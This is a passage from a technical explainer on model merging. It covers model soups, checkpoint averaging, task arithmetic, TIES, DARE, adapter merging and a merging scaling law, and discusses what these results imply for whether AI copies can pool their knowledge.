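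For deeper networks, the proof has to assume that the units in each layer have independent weights. This is true before training, but nobody has shown that it remains true afterwards. The required width also grows rapidly from layer to layer. To keep the error below ε, each layer needs roughly (1/ε)^n units, where n is the number of units in the previous layer. With five inputs and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that means 100,000 units in the first hidden layer and 10^100,000 in the second. The proof allows narrower layers if the weights vary in only a few important ways, which training might cause.

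*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, for networks without ReLU or any similar function, all the best solutions are connected after reordering, but not necessarily by straight lines.

So the conjecture is still open for the networks that people want to merge. Practical methods for matching units have had some success, but Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite found in *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* that reordering alone was not enough to merge experts from different base models. Even a full proof would cover only networks trained on the same task, not experts that have learned different things.

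### Why task vectors can add up

When experts have learned different things, averaging them can lose some of what each knows even if the barrier between them is low. Suppose a French expert has a loss of 1 on French text and a chemistry expert has a loss of 3 on the same text. Their average could have a loss of 2. That is on the straight line between the two losses, so there is no barrier, but half of the French expert's advantage is gone.

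Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, identified the condition under which each expert keeps its whole advantage, and called it weight disentanglement. Let θ₀ be the base model's weights, τ₁ and τ₂ the task vectors of two experts, and α₁ and α₂ their scaling factors. The two tasks must have no inputs in common. The model is disentangled if the merged weights θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ give

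- the same output as θ₀ + α₁τ₁ on every input from task 1,
- the same output as θ₀ + α₂τ₂ on every input from task 2,
- the same output as the base model on everything else.

A small network can meet this condition perfectly. Suppose its output is w₁ReLU(x) + w₂ReLU(−x), with both weights equal to 1 in the base model. One expert learns to triple positive inputs, which changes w₁ to 3. Another learns to multiply the size of negative inputs by five, which changes w₂ to 5. Adding both task vectors to the base gives weights of 3 and 5, and the merged network does both tasks exactly as the experts do. If the second expert had instead changed w₁ to 5, the sum would have set w₁ to 7, which is wrong for both tasks.

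Real models come close to this condition only near the base. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested image classifiers built on the pretrained model CLIP and measured how often the merged model's prediction differed from the relevant expert's. The predictions rarely differed when the scaling factors were small, but often did once the factors exceeded 1. This helps explain why the best factor is usually below 1, and why merging tends to work better after short, gentle fine-tuning.

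An earlier explanation was that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network's output responds in a straight-line fashion:

output ≈ base output + (change in weights) × (slope of the output at the base)

If the straight-line approximation were accurate, the effects of two task vectors would add up. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by replacing their smallest model with its straight-line approximation and adding the task vectors of eight experts. Average accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.1%, so the curved part of the model's response, which the approximation leaves out, contributed to accuracy.

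But the approximation had less interference. After merging, it kept 81.9% of its single-task accuracy, compared with 76.5% for the ordinary model. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the approximation directly, and the merged accuracy rose to 76.5%. For their largest model the gain was smaller, from 85.1% to 88.5%. According to *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026), this kind of training can double memory use and take two to three times as long.

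The same study argues that the method works because it makes task vectors nearly orthogonal, meaning that they point in unrelated directions. It also proposes a way to encourage this during training that takes less compute. Orthogonal task vectors can still interfere. For example, a network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another, with both weights equal to 1. Fine-tuning one expert raises the first weight to 2, and fine-tuning another raises the second weight to 2. These changes are orthogonal and each expert doubles its input, but adding both changes to the original network makes it multiply its input by four.

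Disentanglement seems to depend on pretraining. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the eight-task experiment with experts that all started from the same random weights. With their smallest model, the experts averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but the merged model scored only 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. The comparison is imperfect because these experts were poor and had probably moved a long way from their starting point. Still, the result agrees with Frankle and colleagues' finding that models need a common ancestor that has already been trained.

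Disentanglement also doesn't guarantee that a merged model is good at a task, because a model that copies its experts perfectly copies their weaknesses too. And the definition assumes that each input belongs to only one task. A chemistry question in French belongs to two, and the definition doesn't specify how the merged model should answer it. Disentanglement therefore offers no guarantee for problems that need two kinds of expertise at once.

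### What the theory cannot predict

These results give conditions under which a merge should work, and developers can test some of them easily. Measuring a barrier takes only a few dozen evaluations and no training. Predicting how much a large merged model will know is much harder. The distance bound, for example, depends on how sharply the loss curves, which nobody can calculate in advance for a model with billions of weights. Assuming the worst-case curvature would not help, because the harmful directions that Chen and colleagues found are so steep that the bound would allow almost any loss.

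A merged model can forget a great deal even when the barrier is near zero. The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next word, averaged over many words. Suppose some fact matters for one word in a million, and merging lowers the probability of the right word from 90% to 0.1%. For practical purposes the model has lost the fact, but its average loss rises by only 0.000007. Losing a thousand such facts would raise the average by 0.007, which few researchers would count as a barrier. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out how much knowledge survives and how that changes as developers add more experts. Even the known law relating loss to the number of experts comes from fitting curves to measurements.

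## Averaging models trained for the same task

The simplest merging experiments use models trained for the same task. The models have no competing skills, so these experiments isolate the effect of averaging. The first ones averaged a single network with earlier versions of itself.

### Averaging one training run

Mathematicians worked out in the late 1980s that averaging the successive positions of a noisy search can bring it closer to its goal. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a practical method for neural networks called stochastic weight averaging, which averages checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights saved during training.

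They train an image classifier in the ordinary way for about three quarters of the usual time. At this point most developers would lower the learning rate towards zero, so that the weights settle. Izmailov and colleagues instead hold it at a fairly high value, or let it fall and jump back up in cycles, which keeps the weights moving. After each pass through the data, or at the end of each cycle, they update a running average:

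new average = (n × old average + current weights) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of checkpoints already in the average. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, averaging raised the accuracy of a 164-layer network from 78.5% to 79.8% with no extra training. An ensemble of 6 to 12 networks, which took the same time to train but far longer to run, also reached 79.8%.

In another test, they trained a different network from scratch on the same photographs and never lowered the learning rate. The checkpoints from the second half of training each scored about 65%, but averaging their weights produced a network that scored 81.7%, slightly better than the 80.8% the network reached with ordinary training. Averaging can't have added knowledge, since every checkpoint came from one run on one dataset. The run had presumably learned most of what it needed, but the large steps kept the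 weights from settling on good values.

### Model soups

Developers who fine-tune a model usually try many settings, keep the version that scores best and throw the rest away. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the versions instead. A uniform soup is the average of all of them. A greedy soup is more selective:

1. Set aside some training examples (about 2% of them, in this case), score every version on them and rank the versions from best to worst.
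2. Put the best version in the soup.
3. Average the next version in. Keep it if the soup's score on the held-out examples does not fall, and otherwise take it out again.
4. Continue down the list.

A greedy soup starts with the best version, so it can't do worse than that version on the held-out examples, though it could still do worse on new ones.

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of CLIP 72 times on ImageNet, varying the learning rate, the length of training and how they altered the images. The greedy soup kept 5 of the 72. They repeated the experiment with 58 fine-tuned versions of ViT-G, a much larger image model from Google, and the greedy soup kept 14. They also tested the models on five collections of images that differ from ImageNet's usual photographs, including sketches and objects in unusual positions. The table gives accuracy in percent, and "shifted images"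 is the average across the five collections.

| | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, shifted images | ViT-G, ImageNet | ViT-G, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 | 90.72 | 84.38 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 | – | – |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 | 90.94 | 85.02 |
| Ensemble of all models | 81.19 | 50.77 | – | – |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 | 90.93 | 84.33 |

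The ViT-G soup set a new record on ImageNet, though it beat the best single model by 0.22 percentage points, or about 110 of the 50,000 test images. The gains on shifted images were larger, especially for CLIP. On those images, the soups even beat the greedy ensembles.

Soups helped language models less. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BERT and T5, 32 times each on four text classification tasks. The greedy soups scored 0 to 0.8 points higher than the best single models. An ensemble's confidence also matches its accuracy more closely than a single model's does, and soups lacked this advantage.

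Later results for language models are similar. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes three runs that started from one pretrained model and trained on about 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with different learning rates and data orders. The average of the three models outscored each of them on a test of 500 mathematics problems. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) reports on four nearly identical training runs of a model that ranks search results. Their average matched the best run on one benchmark and beat all four on another, but the gains were about the size of the ordinary differences between runs.

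### Why the average can beat its ingredients

Suppose the ideal value of some weight is 5.0, and the loss grows with the square of the distance from that value. Three training runs end at 5.3, 4.8 and 5.2. Their squared errors average 0.057, but the average of the three weights is 5.1, which has a squared error of 0.01. Most of the error cancels because the runs ended on different sides of 5.0.

Averaging cannot remove an error that all the runs share. If a flaw in the data pushed every run 0.5 too high, they would end at 5.8, 5.3 and 5.7. Their average would be 5.6, with a squared error of 0.36, which is worse than the second run's 0.09.

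Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, put this into a formula for averaging N training runs that branch off from one checkpoint, with K checkpoints taken from each run. If the loss near its lowest point has the shape of a smooth bowl and the runs are independent, then

expected extra loss = B + V₁ / (N × K) + V₂ / N

B comes from errors common to all the runs. V₁ comes from fluctuations in the weights within a run, and V₂ from errors that arise during a run and persist, for example because of the order of its data. K is an effective number, smaller than the count of checkpoints if neighbouring ones have similar errors. Taking more checkpoints from one run reduces only the V₁ term, while adding runs reduces both terms.

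In such a bowl, the averaged model always has a lower loss than the mean loss of its ingredients, unless they are all identical. It beats the best ingredient only if the ingredients are about equally good and their errors cancel well. This is probably why the uniform CLIP soup, which included some poor models, did worse on ImageNet than the best single model.

A second explanation is that the averaged model lies closer to the middle of a wide area of low loss. Izmailov and colleagues found that ordinary training tends to stop near the edge of such an area, beside a steep rise. The loss landscape shifts slightly on new data, which can leave a model near the edge on the slope but matters less for a model near the middle. When they moved the weights away from each solution in ten random directions, the error rose more slowly around the averaged model. The averaged model often had slightly higher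 loss on the training data than the ordinary model, but it did better on new images.

How much flatness matters is less certain. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022) cites an argument that averaging may help whatever the shape of the loss, and Izmailov and colleagues themselves mention the objection that no known measure of flatness explains performance on new data. It is more certain that errors cancel, since this follows from simple arithmetic wherever the loss is roughly bowl-shaped.

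An averaged model also behaves like an ensemble of the original models when their weights are close together. If the weights differ by a small distance d, the models' outputs differ roughly in proportion to d, but the averaged model's output differs from the ensemble's only in proportion to d². When Izmailov and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-100, the averaged model chose the same label as the ensemble for 95% of the images, while successive members of the ensemble agreed with each other on at most 87%.

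### When soups fail

All of this assumes the models are in the same basin. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers between fine-tuned models mainly when the learning rate was high. CLIP models trained at a rate of 0.0001 ended up far from the base model, and averaging two of them could produce a model worse than either. The greedy recipe usually leaves such models out, because they also tend to be less accurate on their own.

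But averaging runs that are too similar helps little, because they make the same mistakes. In the CLIP experiments, averaging two models tended to help more when their task vectors differed more in direction. Huang and colleagues found the same with branches of a language model, where the correlation between how closely two branches aligned and how much they gained from averaging was −0.80. The best models to average therefore differ as much as they can while staying in the same basin. Huang and colleagues warn that more aggressive changes to the training settings can make the merged model worse than its members, and they accepted a branch only if its training loss stayed within 1% of the standard run's.

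Models trained with the same recipe can still lose some accuracy when their weights are mixed. *Altair-Nidhogg* compares text-labelling models that differ only in their random seed. Accuracy dipped by 0.7 points along the line between the weights of one pair, while a second pair had no clear dip in general accuracy.

Averaging fails when the models don't share a starting model, even if they have learned the same things. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that averages of separately pretrained language models scored close to random guessing. When the runs instead continued the pretraining of an existing model, their average slightly outperformed an ensemble.

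### Averaging during pretraining

Developers of large language models have returned to the older practice of averaging checkpoints from one run, which avoids the problem of different basins. For example, the finished base model described in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is an average of its last six checkpoints.

The largest published study is ByteDance's *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025). The team trained models with between 411 million and 200 billion weights and averaged checkpoints from the long phase of training in which the learning rate is constant. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, averaging raised the score of a 13-billion-weight model from 31.1 to 36.6 and that of a 100-billion-weight model from 54.3 to 61.6.

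These gains look large partly because the checkpoints had not yet converged. Li and colleagues split a training run in two and lowered the learning rate in one branch. The averaged checkpoints from the other branch performed much better at first, but by the end the two were about equal. Averaging also helped little once the learning rate was very low. Early in training, the weights were changing so fast that including older checkpoints could make the averaged model worse.

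Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, explain why averaging can replace a falling learning rate. Suppose a model moves from checkpoint 0 to checkpoint 3 by subtracting the updates g₁, g₂ and g₃ from its weights in turn. The average of the four checkpoints is

checkpoint 0 − (¾ g₁ + ½ g₂ + ¼ g₃)

A run whose learning rate fell steadily would end at the same point as the averaged model if its updates were otherwise the same. In practice they differ slightly, because smaller steps lead to different weights and so to different gradients. Tian and colleagues compared the two methods on a model with 16.3 billion weights that had already trained on 10.2 trillion tokens. After another 400 billion tokens, the averaged model scored 63.95 across a range of benchmarks, and the model whose learning rate had fallen scored 62.67.

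In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) found less support for using averaging in place of a falling learning rate. Across seven tasks, including translation, speech recognition and medical imaging, averaging cut the computing time needed to reach a target score by about 15%. It improved the final scores only slightly, and worked best when combined with a falling learning rate. Their models were much smaller than Tian and colleagues', which may explain some of the disagreement.

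Other experiments support the view that averaging removes noise. In *Extra-Merge*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined neighbouring checkpoints of a language model with 124 million weights. The midpoint between two checkpoints had a lower loss than either, as if training were bouncing from side to side of a valley. The loss fell steadily along the path from one average to the next, so averaging had removed most of the sideways motion and kept the progress along the valley.

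A drawback of averaging checkpoints is that the older ones have had less training. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, measured this effect on a small language model whose learning rate had already fallen to 5% of its peak. A plain average of recent checkpoints was slightly worse than the last checkpoint alone. Mixing 40% of that average with 60% of the last checkpoint was slightly better, by less than 0.001 bits per byte of text.

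Huang and colleagues combined both kinds of averaging. They started three branches from one checkpoint of a model with 7.9 billion weights and trained each on 600 billion tokens. An average across the branches scored 68.96, compared with 68.55 for the best average within one branch, but used three times as much training. With total training held equal, the average across branches scored 68.72, a gain of only 0.17 points.

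### Noise and knowledge

The models in a soup are trained for the same task on the same or nearly the same data, so the differences between them are mostly error, and averaging improves the soup by shrinking those differences. Experts in different subjects also differ, but their differences include the knowledge that a merge is supposed to keep. Averaging shrinks both kinds of difference equally, so it dilutes a discovery that only one model has made as much as it dilutes an error that only one model makes.

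Soups therefore support only a modest version of the claim that AIs can merge what they know. Copies of an AI that do the same work and drift apart by chance can often be merged without loss, and with a small gain in reliability. A huge number of copies would hardly increase that gain. According to Huang and colleagues' formula, averaging ten independent runs removes 90% of the error that averaging can remove, so going from ten runs to a million could remove only the last 10%. In their experiments, going from two branches to five raised the best score from 68.79 to 69.08, and each extra branch added less than the one before.

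Their results also give little sign that merging adds knowledge. After the same fine-tuning, the average of three branches beat the single-branch average in mathematics, coding, reasoning, following instructions and using software tools, but scored lower on knowledge, at 69.3 compared with 70.5. The difference may be due to chance, since the merged model had been slightly ahead on professional knowledge before fine-tuning.

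Wortsman and colleagues also made one soup from models that had learned different things. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on six datasets, including food, cars, textures and scenes, and averaged the fine-tuned models with the original. The soup scored 6.4 points higher than the original on CIFAR-100, which was not one of the six. So averaging can combine improvements from different sources when they help with a common task. But the test did not measure how well the soup could still identify a dish or a make of car, and the result depended heavily on which models were included.

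## Combining models trained for different tasks

Averaging works well for models trained on the same task, but averaging ten models trained on different subjects shrinks each one's weight changes to a tenth of their size. Adding all the changes at full strength makes them interfere with each other. Most merging methods try to avoid both problems.

### Adding and subtracting skills

Ilharco and colleagues, who introduced task arithmetic, tried subtracting task vectors as well as adding them. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic internet comments and subtracted the task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. A random vector of the same size left the share at 4.8%, so the effect came from the direction of the change.

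They also combined task vectors by analogy. Suppose a developer has labelled Amazon reviews, marked as positive or negative, but only unlabelled Yelp reviews. The developer can train one expert to judge Amazon reviews and two more simply to predict the text of each site's reviews, then compute

Yelp judging ≈ Amazon judging + (Yelp text − Amazon text)

where each term is a task vector. With a medium-sized version of the language model T5, the Amazon expert alone judged 92.3% of Yelp reviews correctly, the combination 93.0%, and an expert trained on labelled Yelp reviews 93.4%. Nobody had taught any of the three ingredients to judge Yelp reviews, so the merge put together something new, though the Amazon expert was already most of the way there.

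Other people's models helped less. For each of four text tasks, Ilharco and colleagues searched 427 public models for the one whose task vector most improved their own model fine-tuned for that task. Adding these vectors raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6.

Adding many task vectors at full strength can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *Learning Not to Interfere*, Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) added the task vectors of seven other experts to an image classifier that read house numbers with 97.6% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 41.0%, even though they had not weakened the classifier's own changes.

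### TIES

Prateek Yadav and colleagues proposed TIES in 2023 to deal with such collisions. They blamed two things. Fine-tuning leaves many small changes that are mostly noise, and different experts push the same weight in opposite directions. TIES handles them in three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest changes and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the trimmed changes. The sign of the total becomes the sign of the merged change.
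3. Average only the changes that have this sign, ignoring zeros and changes with the opposite sign.

*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) defines the merged weight as the base weight plus λ times this average. The following example has four weights and two experts, and trimming removes the smallest change in each task vector.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
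| Task vector of A | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Task vector of B | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Plain average | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A after trimming | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B after trimming | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| TIES | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

For the first and third weights, trimming removes one expert's small opposing change and keeps the other's change in full. Both experts raise the second weight, so TIES averages their changes. Their changes to the fourth weight have opposite signs. The total is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is positive, so TIES keeps A's 0.6 and discards B's −0.4. The merged weight is therefore the same as A's and 1.0 higher than B's. If B's change had been −0.7, the total would have been negative and the merged change would have jumped from 0.6 to −0.7.

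The plain average is closer to both experts than the TIES result is, measured by straight-line distance between weights. TIES can do better only if the large weight changes account for most of each skill and the small ones hardly matter.

In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) merged eight image classifiers fine-tuned from a small version of CLIP. Before merging, the classifiers averaged 89.9% on their own tasks. The merged model scored 65.9% with plain weight averaging, 69.8% with task arithmetic and 73.8% with TIES. The three methods ranked in the same order for seven T5 models fine-tuned on language tasks, but TIES beat task arithmetic by only about 2 points.

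In principle, TIES also preserves rare knowledge better than averaging does. If one expert in a hundred makes a large change to a weight and the others don't change it, averaging keeps 1% of the change and TIES keeps all of it. But if the others each make a small change in the opposite direction that survives trimming, those changes can add up to more than the large one, and TIES then discards what the one expert learned.

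### DARE

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, found that they could throw away most of a task vector at random. Their method, DARE, sets each change to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.9, about nine changes in ten disappear and the rest become ten times as large. The expected value of a change Δ stays the same:

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10Δ = Δ

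Each unit in a network adds up the effects of many weights, so the random errors partly cancel. If 4,096 changes contribute equally and in the same direction to one sum, a drop rate of p = 0.9 gives a typical error of 3/√4096, or about 5%, in that sum. Wider layers add up more terms, which may be why Yu and colleagues could use higher drop rates in larger models. A model with 70 billion weights could lose 99% of its changes with little effect. Without rescaling, dropping even 30% or 40% of the changes made models noticeably worse.

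Randomly dropping weight changes before a merge makes the task vectors overlap less. With p = 0.9, two experts both keep their change to a given weight 1% of the time. Yu and colleagues combined DARE with task arithmetic to merge models of 13 billion weights specialised in following instructions, mathematics and code. Merging with the instruction model raised the mathematics model's score on school mathematics problems by 3.18% and the coding model's score on a programming test by 19.57%. The coding model was probably weak before the merge, given how much it improved. Another of their merges, with 7 billion weights, ranked first in its size class on a public leaderboard.

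DARE may have contributed little to this. Dropping and rescaling leave every change the same on average, so the merged weights are, on average, the ones task arithmetic would give. If one expert raises a weight by 0.6 and another lowers it by 0.4, the expected sum is still 0.2. On Horoi and colleagues' eight image tasks, DARE scored 69.6% and task arithmetic 69.8%.

The conditions under which DARE fails matter more for the claim about pooling knowledge. In the models Yu and colleagues examined, ordinary fine-tuning rarely changed a weight by more than 0.002. After continued pretraining on large amounts of text, the changes reached about 0.03 and DARE stopped working. Yu and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly unlocks abilities the base model already has. If they are right, many successful merges combine different ways of using shared knowledge, so these merges are weaker evidence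 about merging models that have each learned a lot that is new.

### Merging adapters

An adapter changes a layer by a product, BA, and averaging two adapters' products gives a different result from averaging their Bs and As separately:

- average of the products: ½ (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)
- product of the averages: ¼ (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two terms each pair a B with an A it was never trained with. In the smallest case, B and A are single numbers. Adapter 1 has B = 2 and A = 3, and adapter 2 has B = −2 and A = −3. Both change the weight by 6, and so does the average of their products. But the separate averages of B and A are both 0, so the second method loses the change that both adapters make.

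Many pairs of B and A give the same product, so this is the same problem as two networks with their units in different orders. Horoi and colleagues advise against merging the B and A tables separately. Lotfi and colleagues found a small difference between the methods, which may be partly because their adapters started from the same values.

Averaging the products can produce a change whose rank is too high for an adapter of the original size, because the sum of ten products of rank 8 can have a rank of 80. An engineer can store the merged change in a larger adapter or add it to the base model's weights.

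Adapters usually merge less well than fully fine-tuned models, even when the products are merged correctly. Horoi and colleagues trained both kinds on the eight image tasks. The table gives average accuracy in percent after 2,048 training steps, which is about the usual length, and after the number of steps that gave the best merge.

| | Experts | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
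| Full fine-tuning, 2,048 steps | 89.9 | 65.9 | 69.8 | 73.8 | 69.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, best length | – | 65.9 | 72.7 | 75.8 | 72.6 |
| Adapters, 2,048 steps | 87.6 | 60.3 | 61.1 | 50.7 | 58.8 |
| Adapters, best length | – | 65.4 | 67.0 | 66.9 | 64.7 |

The adapters were 2.3 points worse than the full fine-tunes on their own tasks but up to 23 points worse after merging. The base model scores 48.3% on the same tasks, so the TIES merge of the long-trained adapters kept almost none of the gain from fine-tuning. Long training harmed higher-rank adapters less.

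### How long the experts train

The table also shows that better experts can make worse merges. Between 256 and 2,048 training steps, the fully fine-tuned image experts improved from 88.4% to about 90%, while merges of them made with task arithmetic, TIES and DARE each fell by 2 to 3 points. Horoi and colleagues saw the same pattern in T5 models with 220 million to 3 billion weights. Plain averages of fully fine-tuned experts did not get worse, but they were the weakest merges throughout.

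Their proposed explanation is that experts learn the easy examples early, and that late training consists largely of memorising hard ones, such as unusual or mislabelled pictures. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the examples accounted for more than half of the remaining loss. To measure memorisation, the researchers trained 40 models on each dataset, each with a different handful of examples left out. They then compared confidence in a picture's correct label between models that had trained on that picture and models that had not. The gap grew from 0.21 at 256 steps to 0.45 at 2,048 for the hardest pictures, but never exceeded 0.01 for easy ones.

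Memorising an unusual example takes weight changes that help with little else, and these interfere with other experts' weight changes. More than half of the examples that the merged models forgot were among the hardest 30%. But leaving the hardest examples out of training made the merged models worse, so the experts evidently learn something useful from those examples too.

Stopping training sooner is a simple way to improve the merged model. Horoi and colleagues trained each T5 expert only until its accuracy on held-out examples stopped improving, which took 485 steps on average. These experts were individually as good as those trained for 2,048 steps, and merging them with task arithmetic gave 75.0% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the experts trained longer.

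*Are we Merging the Right Models?* complicates this advice. Its experiments used adapters on newer language models with 0.8 to 4 billion weights. Training lengths ranged from a quarter to five times the length that gave each adapter its lowest validation loss. Plain averages got 14 to 23 points worse by the end. TIES merges peaked well after the length with the lowest validation loss, scoring 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than they had at that length. The proposed explanation is that longer training produces experts that capture their task better but contain more noise, much of which TIES filters out.

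Horoi and colleagues had found the opposite for TIES, whose merges of image adapters lost 16 points with long training. The newer experiments used larger models, adapters of twice the rank and a constant learning rate, and no one has yet established which of these differences matters. In both studies, plain averages of adapters got worse as training went on. This suggests that for AI copies that learn on the job for months, the merging method would matter a great deal, and that unusual cases seen by only one copy would be among the first things lost.

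### Preparing experts for a merge

Stopping early limits the damage that an expert does to others. Ramesh and colleagues reduce it more directly, by giving each expert a little further training before the merge. Two goals guide this training:

- on inputs from its own task, the expert should keep giving the answers it already gives;
- on inputs from the other experts' tasks, it should answer as the base model would.

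Training minimises the distance from the first set of answers plus λ times the distance from the second. It doesn't require correct answers, because the original expert and the base model supply the targets.

Adding seven other task vectors cut the house-number classifier's accuracy from 97.6% to 41.0%, but only to 94.9% when those seven experts had gone through this preparation. Some interference remained, mainly between house numbers and handwritten digits, which are similar tasks. In merges of language models, the gains over the best existing methods were at most 2.9%.

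The method reduces the independence that makes merging attractive, because each team needs sample inputs from every other team's task and so must know in advance which experts it will merge with. The preparation also trains a chemistry expert to behave like the base model on physics questions, even where its knowledge of chemistry might have helped. This helps prevent damage, but makes the method less suitable for merging experts in the hope of finding links between their fields.

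### The merging scaling law

In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used 10,866 merged models to measure how much each additional expert contributes. They started from base models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and fine-tuned nine experts from each: five in branches of mathematics, one each in physics, chemistry and biology, and one in coding. They then merged different selections of the nine using plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, and measured the loss on text from all nine subjects.

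For a base model of a given size, the average loss after merging k experts followed the formula

loss = floor + A / (k + b)

The floor is the loss that merging would approach as more similar experts were added. A is the size of the tail, the part of the loss that adding experts can remove, and b is a small correction that improves the fit when k is low. Larger base models had a lower floor and usually a slightly smaller tail. With all nine experts merged, the loss was 0.739 for the smallest base model and 0.430 for the one with 32 billion weights.

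The 1/k comes from the way averages behave. Write each expert's task vector as the mean task vector μ plus that expert's own deviation from it. The average of k experts is then

base + μ + e

where e is the average of the k deviations. Consider a single weight, and let σ² be the variance of the deviations across experts. If the experts are independent, averaging k of them divides the variance by k, so e² has an expected value of σ²/k. Near the point base + μ, the loss is approximately

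loss at (base + μ) + s × e + ½ h × e²

where s is the slope of the loss and h its curvature. The deviations are as likely to average out above zero as below it, so the expected value of s × e is zero. That leaves

expected loss = loss at (base + μ) + hσ² / (2k)

The first term is the floor, and hσ²/2 is A. With billions of weights, matrices of curvatures and covariances replace h and σ², but the tail still shrinks as 1/k. The argument assumes that every expert gets equal weight and that the loss is roughly bowl-shaped over the distances involved. For TIES and DARE, it applies to the task vectors after trimming or dropping, so it doesn't account for every step of those methods.

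If b is 0, the tail is A with one expert and A/5 with five, so five experts remove 80% of it. Wang and colleagues instead measured progress as a share of the improvement from one expert to nine. The typical merge passed 85% of that improvement with five experts and 90% with six, close to what the formula gives if b is about 0.7.

The derivation suggests that the loss can fall even as expertise is lost, so a low loss after merging five or six experts doesn't show that they hold most of the knowledge worth merging. A deviation is anything that sets one expert apart from the others, including its expertise. As k grows, the merged model approaches base + μ, to which each expert contributes only 1/k of its changes. The loss falls because the average suits all nine subjects better than a randomly chosen expert does, which is an easy standard to beat because the expert at k = 1 is tested on eight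 subjects it did not study. A model that merged a thousand experts could have a loss almost exactly at the floor while retaining little of what any one of them had learned.

The main measurements also stop at nine experts. Wang and colleagues found the same curve with a pool of 16 subjects, but only on one model with 3 billion weights. Nobody has checked it for the hundreds or thousands of experts that matter in arguments about AI populations. Scores on practical benchmarks were noisier than the loss, and most of their rise came by about three experts, so the law does not predict them precisely.

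The choice of method and the choice of experts both mattered less as more experts were merged. With the 32-billion-weight model, task arithmetic and TIES had a small lead when merging up to three experts, but with eight the four methods were within about 2% of one another. This makes results more predictable for developers, who could also forecast the rest of the loss curve from the losses at one, two and four experts.

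Wang and colleagues also compared merging with fine-tuning one model on all the subjects together. The merged models performed nearly as well as the jointly trained ones, and merging took almost no computing time beyond that needed to train the experts. Merging approximates joint training well when a few experts share a base model and study related subjects.

### Models with internal routing

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. The experts are blocks inside a layer, not separately fine-tuned models. A small component called a router scores the blocks for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, so the model uses only part of its weights for any one token.

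*When Model Merging Breaks Routing* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that merging can disrupt the router's choice of which block processes each token. Averaging two models' routers changes the blocks' scores slightly, which can be enough to change the choice. If two blocks score 0.51 and 0.50, lowering the first score by 0.02 sends the token to the second block. Fine-tuning has given the blocks different specialisms, so misrouting a modest number of tokens can do a lot of harm. The paper's remedy adjusts the merged router using estimates of the loss's curvature, with no further training. It substantially improved merged models in mathematics and coding.

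In *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, the group behind the scaling law (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of the diagnosis. They examined merged versions of three models of this type. Merging changed which blocks the router selected in 27% to 54% of cases. Most of these changes came from earlier layers rather than the router's own weights. The earlier layers had altered the router's input, and the original router would also have chosen differently.

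The researchers then forced the merged models to use the original routes. Accuracy changed by between −1.6 and +1.2 points, with no reliable improvement in any of the six settings. The test can detect damage, because when they scrambled the routers in all 16 layers of one model, restoring the routes recovered 27 to 33 points. The changed routes may do little harm because different selections of blocks often produced similar combined outputs.

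The two results are compatible. Restoring the old routes may not help a merged model whose blocks have also changed, but adjusting its router to the new blocks might. The tests of restored routes used at most 256 questions each, so they could also have missed a gain of a few points. Merging can fail in one more way when the models are mixtures of experts, and an average of the weights does not show whether it has.

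### Merging whatever is available

In most of these experiments, the researchers trained the experts themselves, on clearly separate tasks and with matching settings. Developers of public models use different data and methods, and their aims may overlap or conflict. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* tests merging on such models, using four base models from the Llama and Qwen families and 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. The researchers merged random selections using six methods and tested the merged models on 16 standard benchmarks.

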